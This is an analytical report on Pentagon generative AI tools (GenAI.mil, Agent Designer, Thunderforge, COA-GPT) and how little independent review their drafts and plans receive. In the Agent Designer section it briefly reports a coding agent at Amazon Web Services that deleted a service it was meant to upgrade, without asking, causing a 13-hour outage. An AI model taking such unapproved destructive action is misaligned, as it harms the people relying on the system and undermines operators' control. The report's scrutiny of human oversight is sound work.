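This is the clearest exception to the common design because it identifies the reviewer in advance and leaves a record that the review took place. But it does not bar authors from reviewing their own work, and it sets no minimum review time.

Under these texts, a press release about an exercise needs a planned review and a record of it, while an AI-drafted plan for the same exercise requires only that the user distrust and verify the output. Plans also go through wargames and a commander's decision, but those checks come from planning doctrine and were designed for drafts that officers had written and could explain. The public affairs rule shows that the Pentagon can specify who reviews AI output when it considers the result important enough.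 In this case, the concern was public trust in official information, which the instruction mentions repeatedly.

### From pause to encouragement

The early restrictions were mostly about data. Rathbun warned that LLMs save every prompt, so a sailor's question could reveal sensitive information. Costa's memo cited "data aggregation risks", according to KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. Such risks arise because many harmless details can reveal something sensitive when combined. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Costa was also concerned about cybersecurity and procurement requirements.

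Military personnel already wanted generative AI tools. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, a chatbot platform for government work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that roughly 500 Space Force personnel had used it in six months and that it had 10,000 users across the Pentagon. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the total. Chaillan argued that a ban would push people onto personal devices, where the military has less control. He had a business interest in opposing a ban, but the argument was reasonable. Two years later, DefenseScoop's sources said personnel had been using commercial models for routine paperwork, and one official worried about data spilling into them.

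The Pentagon never fully backed a ban. Task Force Lima's interim guidance urged components to manage the risks of each use instead of forbidding the tools. A later Marine Corps message dates the guidance to October 15, 2023, about two weeks after the Space Force's pause. The Army and the Marine Corps later discouraged their commands from imposing bans.

Approved tools then removed much of the original objection. The Air Force introduced NIPRGPT in June 2024, and more than 80,000 Air Force and Space Force personnel had used it by September, according to *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*. In October the Marine Corps announced authorized LLMs for its unclassified and secret networks, according to a reference in its *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

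These tools gave the services a technical fix for leaks, but the services still relied on users to check the output for accuracy. Their instructions for checking it hardly changed as access grew.

### What the 2026 policies replaced

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy does not appear to have canceled any of the service memos by name. Later orders within the services mainly changed which tool people use.

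The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform that January. The 2026 message replaced only the October 2024 message about available tools, and other approved systems remained in use. It repeats that users must verify outputs and are accountable for what they produce with them. It also relies on the Navy's 2023 memo, which the Marine Corps had marked as superseded thirteen months earlier, so a Marine could reasonably be unsure whether that memo still applies.

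Edwards (2026) reports in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* that the Department of the Navy gave its organizations until April 30 to move to GenAI.mil and 15 days to report their other generative AI tools. Personal and health data stayed off limits. The Army's 2024 and 2025 memos remain in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds them.

Pressure to use the tools grew in December 2025, when Hegseth told all personnel to work AI into their daily routines immediately. DefenseScoop's sources said that the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data to the new platform but had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training for it. Some of the personnel DefenseScoop interviewed wondered who would be to blame if an AI-written risk assessment for a rifle range contained a mistake and someone got hurt. The user would be responsible under the Marine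 Corps message, and the Navy's 2023 memo would also make the organization's leaders accountable.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said of the period before the platform became widely used that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that", according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The Next Web also noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates for the platform. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many mistakes reach its users or how many the users catch.

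## Chatbot and agent-building platforms, from NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

Between June 2024 and December 2025, the Pentagon moved from several experimental chatbots to GenAI.mil, a single platform for commercial models. On all of them, service rules required users to check the answers to their own prompts. In March 2026, GenAI.mil gained Agent Designer, which lets any employee build and share agents. Users can now run instructions that someone else wrote, which makes it harder for them to check the results.

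### The services' own chatbots

The Air Force launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the unclassified network, NIPRNet, as an "experimental bridge" while commercial products went through security approval. The launch notice, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, lists correspondence, background papers and computer code as typical tasks. NIPRGPT could also retrieve information from documents that users uploaded to a private workspace. The notice gives computational efficiency, resource use and security compliance as key metrics for the experiment and does not mention accuracy, though users could send feedback.

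The Air Force never disclosed which models it used for NIPRGPT. They reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center deployed a chatbot, CamoGPT, in the spring of 2024. A team of about eight people hosted open models from Meta, Google and Mistral and did not train any of its own (Comanse 2025, *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*). CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025. Unlike NIPRGPT, it also ran on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, so a staff officer could use it to summarize classified reports.

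In October 2024 the Marine Corps opened both tools to its own personnel and suggested using CamoGPT for award citations and weekly situation reports. Its message, *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024), made users responsible for "sufficient human review" without defining the term. The U.S. Army article *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* recommended but did not require a stricter check, in which a subject matter expert validates every response.

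In May 2025, the Army added a commercial product, the Enterprise LLM Workspace. It runs on Ask Sage, Chaillan's platform, under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. Units had a free month and then paid by usage. By January 2026, the workspace offered more than 23 models, an Army spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026).

### Why the services converged on one platform

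In April 2025, a month before the Workspace opened, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks. Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that NIPRGPT had been "great for training" but was not secure enough for personal information and some sensitive contract data. He also wanted tools that kept proper records. Another Army official, Gabriel Chiulli, described the block as part of a move from experiments to "doing AI for real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

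The Air Force had a reasonable reply in its July 2025 FAQ, which said that a Pentagon red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had tested both the infrastructure and the models. The FAQ also barred users from entering personal data. The Army may still have had grounds for concern, because a careless user could paste in a personnel file despite the ban.

The dispute left soldiers and airmen with different tools for the same work, and officials complained of duplicated spending. Some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting money by building what it could buy. A small government team would also have struggled to keep pace with commercial model releases. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which gave it a way to provide commercial models to its whole workforce.

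GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, months earlier than planned. More than 700,000 people had used it, and they had three weeks to move their work without an export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that five of the six branches had made GenAI.mil their main platform by early February. The sixth, the Coast Guard, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool.

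The convergence was incomplete even within the Pentagon. The Army kept the Workspace and returned CamoGPT to research, including tests of agents.

The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), so users got a choice of models later than some reports suggested. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Grok on the platform by February, and The Next Web reported both models there by June, but they probably mistook announcements for launches. The Pentagon had planned to include Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic.

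### From prompt to finished document

Suppose a captain has to write an after-action report, which records the lessons of an exercise, from six units' notes. On GenAI.mil the work would go roughly like this:

1. The captain logs in with a military ID card. A green banner shows what users may and may not share.
2. The captain uploads the six sets of notes and asks for a two-page report.
3. The software searches the files for relevant passages. It can also search the web through Google.
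4. Gemini writes a draft, and the tool reminds the captain to double-check everything.
5. **The captain reads the draft against the notes and corrects it. This is the only check on the model's answer.**
6. The captain copies the text into an official document and sends it up the chain.

At step 5 the captain is well placed to find mistakes, having chosen the files and perhaps attended the exercise, and can easily discard the draft. A colonel who reads the finished report may also question it, but sees only two polished pages without the notes behind them. The platform does not require the captain to open the notes before copying the text.

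The Pentagon treated step 3, the Google searches, as an important safeguard. According to its launch release, CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the searches "ensure outputs are reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucinations. Searches help with public facts, such as the wording of a regulation, but not with whether a convoy left late on the second day of an exercise, because only the units' notes contain that.

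The addition of ChatGPT and Grok let users check answers by comparing models. Lopez wrote in the Pentagon news story *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that people could now get "a first, second and third opinion". If the models disagree, a user knows which points to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, since three models that read the same mistaken note will probably all repeat the mistake.

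GenAI.mil stores users' chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), and officials have published counts of users, prompts, agents and agent sessions. Users had entered more than 57 million prompts by May 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly described the full audit log, or to have counted how often users correct or reject a draft. That count would be the most useful one for judging whether step 5 works.

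### Claimed savings

The most detailed official example of time saved comes from the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), a press release that the Workspace drafted from prompts. In it, Chiulli said the Army had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, human reviewers would have needed 50,000 hours.

That is a large saving if the descriptions are right. But checking each one for a minute would still have taken 5,000 hours, or a full week's work for 125 people, and the Army mentioned no such effort. It may have checked a sample, which would be sensible for a batch of that size. An error in a personnel description can affect someone's career, so the size of any sample matters.

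The best-known figure for time saved comes from Emil Michael, who said in June 2026 that staff who load their source papers into GenAI.mil can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Even if drafting took no time, five hours would leave five minutes a page to check a 60-page report. Under the old method, staff who spent weeks reading the sources and writing the text found many of the errors along the way and could answer questions about the report afterward.

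Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, gave a similar account in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. He said a short-staffed team that had to write a report for Congress used GenAI.mil and, a week later, called the result its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones.

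In June, CDAO (2026) claimed that the platform was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no measurements. The office made the claim while moving a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto GenAI.mil. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair for speed, but the Pentagon never had to measure Word's factual accuracy because Word doesn't write the report.

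### Agent Designer

On March 10, 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer to Gemini on GenAI.mil. Users describe a job in ordinary language, and the tool helps define it and then builds the agent. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, agents can carry out multistep tasks, draw on various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reported that users could also start with eight ready-made agents, including one that compares proposed actions with the national defense strategy.

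By mid-April, employees had used it to build more than 103,000 agents and had run them in over 1.1 million sessions (a session is one use of one agent by one person), an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. By late June, CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

In an ordinary chat, the person who reads the answer also wrote the question, but people may run a shared agent without ever seeing the instructions someone else wrote for it. Suppose a maintenance sergeant builds an agent that turns unit notes into after-action reports, and tells it to leave out vehicle faults because the battalion records those in a separate system. The sergeant then shares the agent. If a battalion without a separate system runs it on notes that mention eleven brake failures, the report will leave them out.

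The draft contains no false statements, so a major who checks it for errors will find none. The major can discover that the brake failures are missing only by comparing the draft with the original notes or reading the sergeant's instructions. A mistake in one chat usually affects one document, but this omission will recur in every report the agent writes, for every unit that uses it.

The phrase "immediate deployment" suggests that builders can share agents without anyone's approval, and the launch announcements describe no approval step. Robert Malpass, CDAO's deputy for intelligence, praised a test team that was working on "how to evaluate" the safety and reliability of AI workflows, so the method was apparently still in development. Another official cited the agents' authorization at Impact Level 5, but that is a data-protection standard, and the sergeant's agent could meet it while omitting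 every brake failure. CDAO later tried to track agents across the department with Agent Network.

On April 27, seven weeks after the launch, the Pentagon added two newer versions of Gemini, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). If an agent moves to a newer model, its builder's earlier tests may no longer reliably predict how it will behave.

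Having a second person review all 103,000 agents would be impractical and may be unnecessary. The April figures average about eleven sessions per agent, and Breaking Defense noted that a popular agent might have thousands of users while others run only once, so a small share of the agents probably accounts for much of the use. The Pentagon could require someone other than the builder to test the few hundred most popular agents. It could also show every user an agent's instructions next to its output.

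It is less clear whether the agents may act or only draft. Agents in general can send emails or change software, and the Pentagon promised in its announcement to "automate tasks". The published examples are nearly all drafts, summaries and analyses. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's own announcement, lists meeting papers, award submissions and project checklists. Breaking Defense reported that a user is supposed to review the output before submitting it. An official also said that a framework sets "clear operational boundaries" for the agents, but did not explain them. Drafting therefore seems to be the normal use, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a rule that stops an agent from acting on its own.

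A bad draft does no harm until someone uses it, but an agent's action may be hard to undo. Breaking Defense cited a reported case at Amazon Web Services in which a coding agent, without asking anyone, deleted a service it was supposed to upgrade and caused a 13-hour outage.

A draft can still have serious consequences. Staff estimates are among the most popular products of the Pentagon's agents. A staff uses these formal assessments of what an operation will require to judge whether a course of action is feasible. If an agent understates the fuel requirement and the logistics officer accepts its draft, the staff may carry the error into each plan it compares.

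### User numbers

Official counts show very fast growth, though officials and reporters have sometimes overstated it. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web reported them as daily users. In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Michael's 1.5 million was therefore probably everyone who had tried the platform.

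The starting point is also doubtful. Michael compared the 1.5 million with 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people by then. Mazol dated the 80,000 to the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier, but NIPRGPT had passed 80,000 by September 2024.

The latest user figures conflict. In early July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported a total close to Mazol's. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have used an old number, or the two officials may have counted different things.

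| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million unique users | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | DefenseScoop |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| June 23 | More than 1.6 million | CDAO |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| September 22 | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them near-daily | Harper |
| September 24 | More than 2 million in one week | Graham |

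### Training

Training grew far more slowly. According to a widely repeated figure, only 26,000 people had completed training when the platform passed a million users. The figure appears to come from Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), a report on the launch of Agent Designer. Circlo, a website that summarized the news, compared the 26,000 with a total of 1.2 million users, which means about 2 percent had completed training, and added that all upcoming sessions were full. The figure covers formal training, but the Pentagon also offered online lessons, so more people may have had some instruction.

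Michael said that by June 50,000 people had signed up and there was still a waiting list. Even if all of them had finished, they would have made up only about 3 percent of users.

The launch of GenAI.mil confused some Pentagon staff. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes a pop-up message reading "I want YOU to use AI" that made several officials fear someone had hacked the network. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) acknowledges that some employees wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. CDAO offered free training from the first day, but many users saw the tool before they heard about the classes. Some liked the tool at once, while others wanted to know what they could safely do with it.

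### Wide access and slow checking

There is a good case for giving everyone access early. People learn these tools mostly by using them, and many were already using commercial chatbots on their own. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that airmen need AI to be competitive and that it can free them up for more important work. The Next Web noted that mistakes in job descriptions and similar paperwork are fairly low-risk because a human reviewer can catch them. Andrew Mapes, another CDAO leader, argued that a slower approach would let adversaries get ahead.

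Most of this is a persuasive case for giving people access to a chatbot, but a much weaker one for letting them share agents that nobody else has tested. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in the same magazine of "a risk of overconfidence" in systems that can be quite unreliable. After an agent has produced twenty good drafts, users may well trust it more, and they may then read the twenty-first less carefully.

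Officials agree that people must check the output. Michael said of the agents that "you have to review at the end to make sure there's no hallucinations", according to Circlo. But in June, DefenseScoop reported that Michael answered a question about risk with a comparison to a web browser, where policies also forbid certain searches. Such policies address misuse but do not help an honest user notice that a draft is wrong. A browser also normally shows who published a page, whereas a chatbot's draft goes out under the user's own name.

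Michael also stressed that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" and not for those fighting in Central Command. But by July a CDAO task force was using the platform to streamline work for two combat formations, the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Much of that work may be administrative, but the same units also write staff estimates.

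At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said the office was considering how to change its approach to agents and map their work. His main worry was a shortage of computing power, which gives the Pentagon a practical reason to ask which agents it needs. Mazol said at the same conference that the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information further. Agents there could draw on war plans and intelligence, and fewer people would have the clearance to check their drafts.

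## Thunderforge: agents in theater-level planning

The agents on GenAI.mil mostly write separate documents, such as the staff estimates that go into a plan. Thunderforge, a prototype that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) announced on March 5, 2025, applies agents to the plan itself. It is built for planning across a theater, the whole region that a combatant command covers. The agents look for weaknesses in a plan, run simulations of it and present options, and staff officers choose which options reach the commander. Two commands have tested the system, but there is no public evidence yet that it has shaped a real war plan.

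### What DIU ordered

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers and builds AI applications, leads the project. Its contract combines its own agents with the defense firm Anduril's Lattice software platform and Microsoft's LLMs, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. Scale explained in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that Anduril would build Scale's LLM technology into Lattice's modeling and simulation software. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, also named Google as a partner in a post that ForkLog reproduced, though Scale's announcement does not mention Google.

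Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reported that DIU did not disclose the contract's value. OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal* gives only a rough size, in its title.

The first users were Pacific Command and European Command, with other combatant commands to follow if the technology met expectations. DIU listed three tasks for the first deployments:

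- campaign development, which means arranging a series of operations toward a larger goal;
- theater-wide resource allocation, or dividing ships, aircraft, fuel and munitions among those operations;
- strategic assessment, or judging the overall situation and how well the command is doing.

For all three, planners need a lot of data, including unit readiness reports, transport timetables, stockpile levels and the load limits of bridges and ports. Much of it is in old systems that do not work together. Collecting it can take hundreds of hours, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says a theater-level plan can take up to two years to finish, and even small changes can take months. Scale has a commercial interest in making the present process look slow, but few people seem to defend its speed.

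### Drafting plans or criticizing them

Public accounts differ on what the agents mainly do. DIU's 2024 solicitation asked for software that would summarize documents, draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action (COAs) and compare their risks. A 2025 report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, described a narrower role in which several agents work in parallel, criticizing a war plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flagging weaknesses that human planners overlooked.

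By January 2026, Scale AI was emphasizing a third function. It wrote that Thunderforge focused on the harder steps of planning, such as developing courses of action and testing them in simulations, rather than on the paperwork, which LLMs could already handle.

These descriptions can all fit one system, since an agent that finds a weakness and tests a fix has also produced a new option. But the reviewing officer's task differs between them. Officers who wrote a plan know it well and can judge an agent's objections one at a time. A false objection wastes some of their time, and a missed weakness leaves them no worse off than before, unless they have stopped looking for weaknesses themselves. When the agents generate the options, the officers have to find mistakes in plans they did not write. Criticism is therefore the safer use, and Scale's more recent account moves away from it.

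### The workflow

DIU, Scale and reporters have each described parts of the process. Together their accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The system draws on plans, reports and databases, at more than one level of classification.
2. A planner types a request in ordinary language.
3. Several agents work on it, each acting as a digital staff officer with its own models and tools.
4. The agents send scenarios to simulators, which calculate how forces would move, fight and use supplies.
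5. The agents collect the results, write a report and answer the planner's questions. Other agents can change some of the variables and start new runs.
6. **Planners compare the resulting options and select some for the commander. This is the first point at which the public accounts have a person reviewing the agents' work.**
7. The commander chooses a COA.

One of the first simulators Scale planned to connect was SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It models missions from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare, and runs faster than real time. Staffs can use it to compare mixes of forces or examine trade-offs in logistics.

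Operations research analysts normally run such models. They load the scenario, start the run and interpret the output, which can take days. Scale AI presents it as an advantage that planners could now do this themselves, freeing the analysts for harder problems. But an analyst who has worked with a simulator for years knows what it leaves out. If planners stop consulting the analysts, the staff loses a check that probably isn't formally listed anywhere.

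Still, a quick simulation that no specialist has reviewed may well be better than none, provided the commander knows it wasn't reviewed. Scale notes that staffs in a crisis often drop rigorous modeling first because it takes too long.

Scale wants people to check fewer of the intermediate steps. Dan Tadross, its head of public sector, told IEEE Spectrum that operators should move from being "in the loop", which Tadross equated with micromanaging a single process, to being "on the loop", where they judge the options. In a later post, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) called manual review of every piece of data a fatal bottleneck and wrote that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight. A planner who spent one minute on each of 1,000 runs would need almost 17 hours, so in practice the planner would see the runs that the agents selected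 and summarized.

Scale AI promised in 2025 that the agents would always be under human oversight. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), its later paper for European governments, sets out more specific near-term limits. Agents may draft courses of action or redirect surveillance, but people must approve operational tasking and explicitly authorize anything involving escalation or strikes on targets. These are the supplier's design principles, and neither command appears to have published its own rules on who must review Thunderforge's output or what the reviewer must see.

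### A fuel shortfall

In March 2026 Bob Stephenson, Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, described the kind of problem the command wants agents to handle. A staff sending a ship to launch a missile has to ask whether the ship has enough fuel to get there, whether it must refuel afterward, how it will reload, and what condition the launcher and missile are in. The answers all affect one another, Stephenson said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026), which does not mention Thunderforge.

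Suppose officers draft a plan to keep six destroyers on station for 20 days. In the logistics section, they assume that each ship burns 500 barrels of fuel a day, so the six ships need 60,000 barrels in total. A forward depot holds 40,000 barrels, and tankers will deliver 10,000 on day 5 and another 10,000 on day 10, which is exactly enough.

A logistics agent compares the sections of the plan and finds that the operations section calls for higher speeds. The agent cites a fuel table showing that each ship burns 600 barrels a day at those speeds, so the destroyers need 72,000 barrels. They are 12,000 short and will run out on day 17. A human staff could easily make this mistake because different officers wrote the two sections, so it is useful to have an agent catch it.

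The agents then simulate two solutions. Option A brings in another tanker with 12,000 barrels on day 15, and it succeeds in 90 percent of the runs. Option B sends two ships home after day 10, which reduces fuel use to 60,000 barrels, and it succeeds in 70 percent. The agents recommend option A.

A planner can check the shortfall in a few minutes by opening the fuel table and multiplying six ships by 600 barrels by 20 days. Option A's 90 percent chance of success is much harder to check. Suppose only option A depends on the port where the extra tanker loads, and every run assumed that this port would stay open. If there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy closes it, option A's chance of success falls to 63 percent (0.7 × 0.9), and option B is better. Running the simulation another 10,000 times would not reveal the problem, because every run would contain the same assumption. The planner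 would need a list of the simulator's assumptions, or an analyst who knows them.

An option that the agents never generated is even harder to notice. For example, an ally might have 15,000 barrels to spare at a nearby depot, but the agreement that covers it is in a file the agents cannot open. Checking the report's numbers and citations would not reveal the depot, but a logistics officer who had worked with that ally might remember it. Officers would probably catch more of these omissions if they sketched their own options before reading the agents' list.

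The agents' written reasoning would not solve either problem. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for DIU as a contractor, acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that an LLM might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Anyone with a map can catch that error, but not a bad assumption about a port. Scale AI itself warns that a persuasive rationale can hide manipulation or error, and recommends independent verification instead. Its paper for Europe also warns of "wrong influence", where a recommendation shortens deliberation or directs attention to the wrong place. In the fuel example, the staff might spend its remaining hours on the details of option A.

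### What has been tested

The best-documented trial took place during Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which Pacific Command's staff and its component headquarters face a simulated enemy. The exercise also helps certify the components as combat-ready. Stephenson said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command was using online AI tools in the exercise for the first time, and that the second half would add Thunderforge for simulation and assessing courses of action. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the command had tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, probably the same event.

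Neither report describes how well the agents did, such as how many of their objections were wrong, how many the staff accepted, or whether the human umpires found weaknesses the agents had missed.

| Function | Where it was promised or described | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing planning documents | DIU's 2024 solicitation | Staffs already used LLMs in planning by January 2026, according to Scale AI |
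| Drafting plans and orders | DIU's 2024 solicitation | Scale AI later put such paperwork outside Thunderforge's focus |
| Criticizing a plan from several viewpoints | IEEE Spectrum, 2025 | Pacific Command tested some functions in June 2025, with no published results |
| Simulating and comparing COAs | DIU's solicitation and 2025 release | Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry; tests continued at both commands in January 2026 |
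| Updating plans from live data | Scale AI, January 2026 | "Not yet a capability" at that time |

### The 36 percent claim

The most specific performance claim appeared in marketing material in the autumn of 2026. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI's sponsored page on Defense One's website, promises "real-world results" from Thunderforge at both commands and offers an eBook to readers who fill in a form.

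Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization," planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster and the quality of their work equaled or exceeded that of control groups. The item credits reporting by Breaking Defense, but it also describes the same eBook, so it is probably a paraphrase of another promotion.

There appears to be no public information on which organization ran the test, how many teams took part, how experienced the planners were, what the task was, or how quality was measured. It is also unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge or another of Scale's products.

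The two versions also describe different time savings. One is in mission analysis (working out what the orders require), which is only one early step in planning. The other, on the sponsored page, is a promised 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time." If planning takes 20 days, including five for mission analysis, a 36 percent cut in mission analysis saves 1.8 days, or 9 percent of the total.

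A time saving of about a third is plausible for a step with so much reading and summarizing, and the use of control groups is a good sign. The claim about quality is harder to accept without details. If agents slightly improved the work of nine teams but led the tenth to misread its mission, the average score could still equal the control groups' despite the tenth team's serious failure.

Scale's own policy papers are more cautious than its advertising. In *Agentic Warfare*, a June 2026 brief on wargaming, Scale AI wrote that AI pilot programs had produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing. It asked the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without agents in every major wargame that uses AI, and named automation bias and premature trust among the risks. Tadross and Jonker (2026) added in a post introducing the brief that the Pentagon must learn where AI helps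 planning and where it does not. The 36 percent test may have come after June, or may have been too small to change the company's view.

Publishing the basic design of such a test need not reveal any war plans. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), for example, reports that a trial at the Army's staff college compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents.

### Status in late 2026

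Scale AI has described the project's maturity in different ways. In January 2026 it called Thunderforge a prototype, with testing underway at both commands. In a July paper, Scale wrote of planning agents "under development and testing", but also of agentic systems "already working" in US combatant commands. By October, Newsroom America was reporting the claim that agents were speeding up planning across both commands through Thunderforge. All of these descriptions could fit a prototype that officers use in exercises.

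Stephenson gave a more modest account from inside Pacific Command. Defense One reported that in March 2026 the command was still "trying to use AI to create agentic workflows". It was also adjusting to losing Anthropic's Claude after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. The command had begun planning in September 2025 to depend less on any single model and was now speeding up that work. It is unclear whether the ban affected Thunderforge directly, since the models that DIU and Scale named for it came from other suppliers.

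As of early December 2026, DIU does not appear to have announced a production contract, an expansion to other commands or an evaluation. The lack of a production contract is only weak evidence of how well the prototype works, because Thunderforge was just 21 months old. Scale AI complained that moving a pilot into a permanent, funded program takes at least two years, and that only one major new AI program had managed it in nearly a decade. Thunderforge most likely remains a prototype that some planners at two headquarters can use, at least for tests and exercises. If its output has gone into a standing war plan, that plan is classified, and any record of who checked the agents' work probably is too.

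## Experiments with machine-generated courses of action

More has been published about the quality of machine-written plans from other trials than from Thunderforge. The most striking result came from a 2025 Air Force experiment, in which 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans from human crews. There is much less evidence on whether people can identify the bad plans. Some trials recorded the errors people caught, but no count of the errors they missed appears to have been published.

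### COA-GPT

The Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT to draft COAs for a commander. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it on a fictional mission in which a task force must cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. The process ran like this:

1. In a standing prompt, the researchers instructed the LLM, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to act as a commander's assistant. They included short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defense.
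2. They added the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. In some runs the model also received a satellite image with the units marked on it.
3. The model wrote a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A unit could either move to a point, fighting whatever it met, or attack a particular enemy unit.
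4. The software drew the plan on a map. **A person reviewed it and typed changes, and the model rewrote it.**
5. Once the person approved the plan, a modified version of the video game StarCraft II played out the battle.

A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and ran each ten times. The best version, which included human feedback, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who played the mission 15 times. Even without feedback, the text-only version on average outscored the earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

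COA-GPT nearly tied with the expert on score but lost more friendly units than the other AI methods. The expert lost the fewest of all and destroyed the most enemy units. Under this scoring, destroying four enemy vehicles offsets losing four tanks, which few commanders would accept as a general rule. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert could direct units throughout the battle. The test therefore compared a fixed plan with live play, and it doesn't show how COA-GPT's plans would compare with plans written by officers.

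The feedback was also somewhat unrealistic, because the researchers chose it in advance. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the same two instructions for every plan. They first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to send only the scout to one bridge and split the other ground units between the two enemy artillery positions. Average scores rose and varied less, so the model could follow corrections, but nobody had to read an unfamiliar plan and find its weakness.

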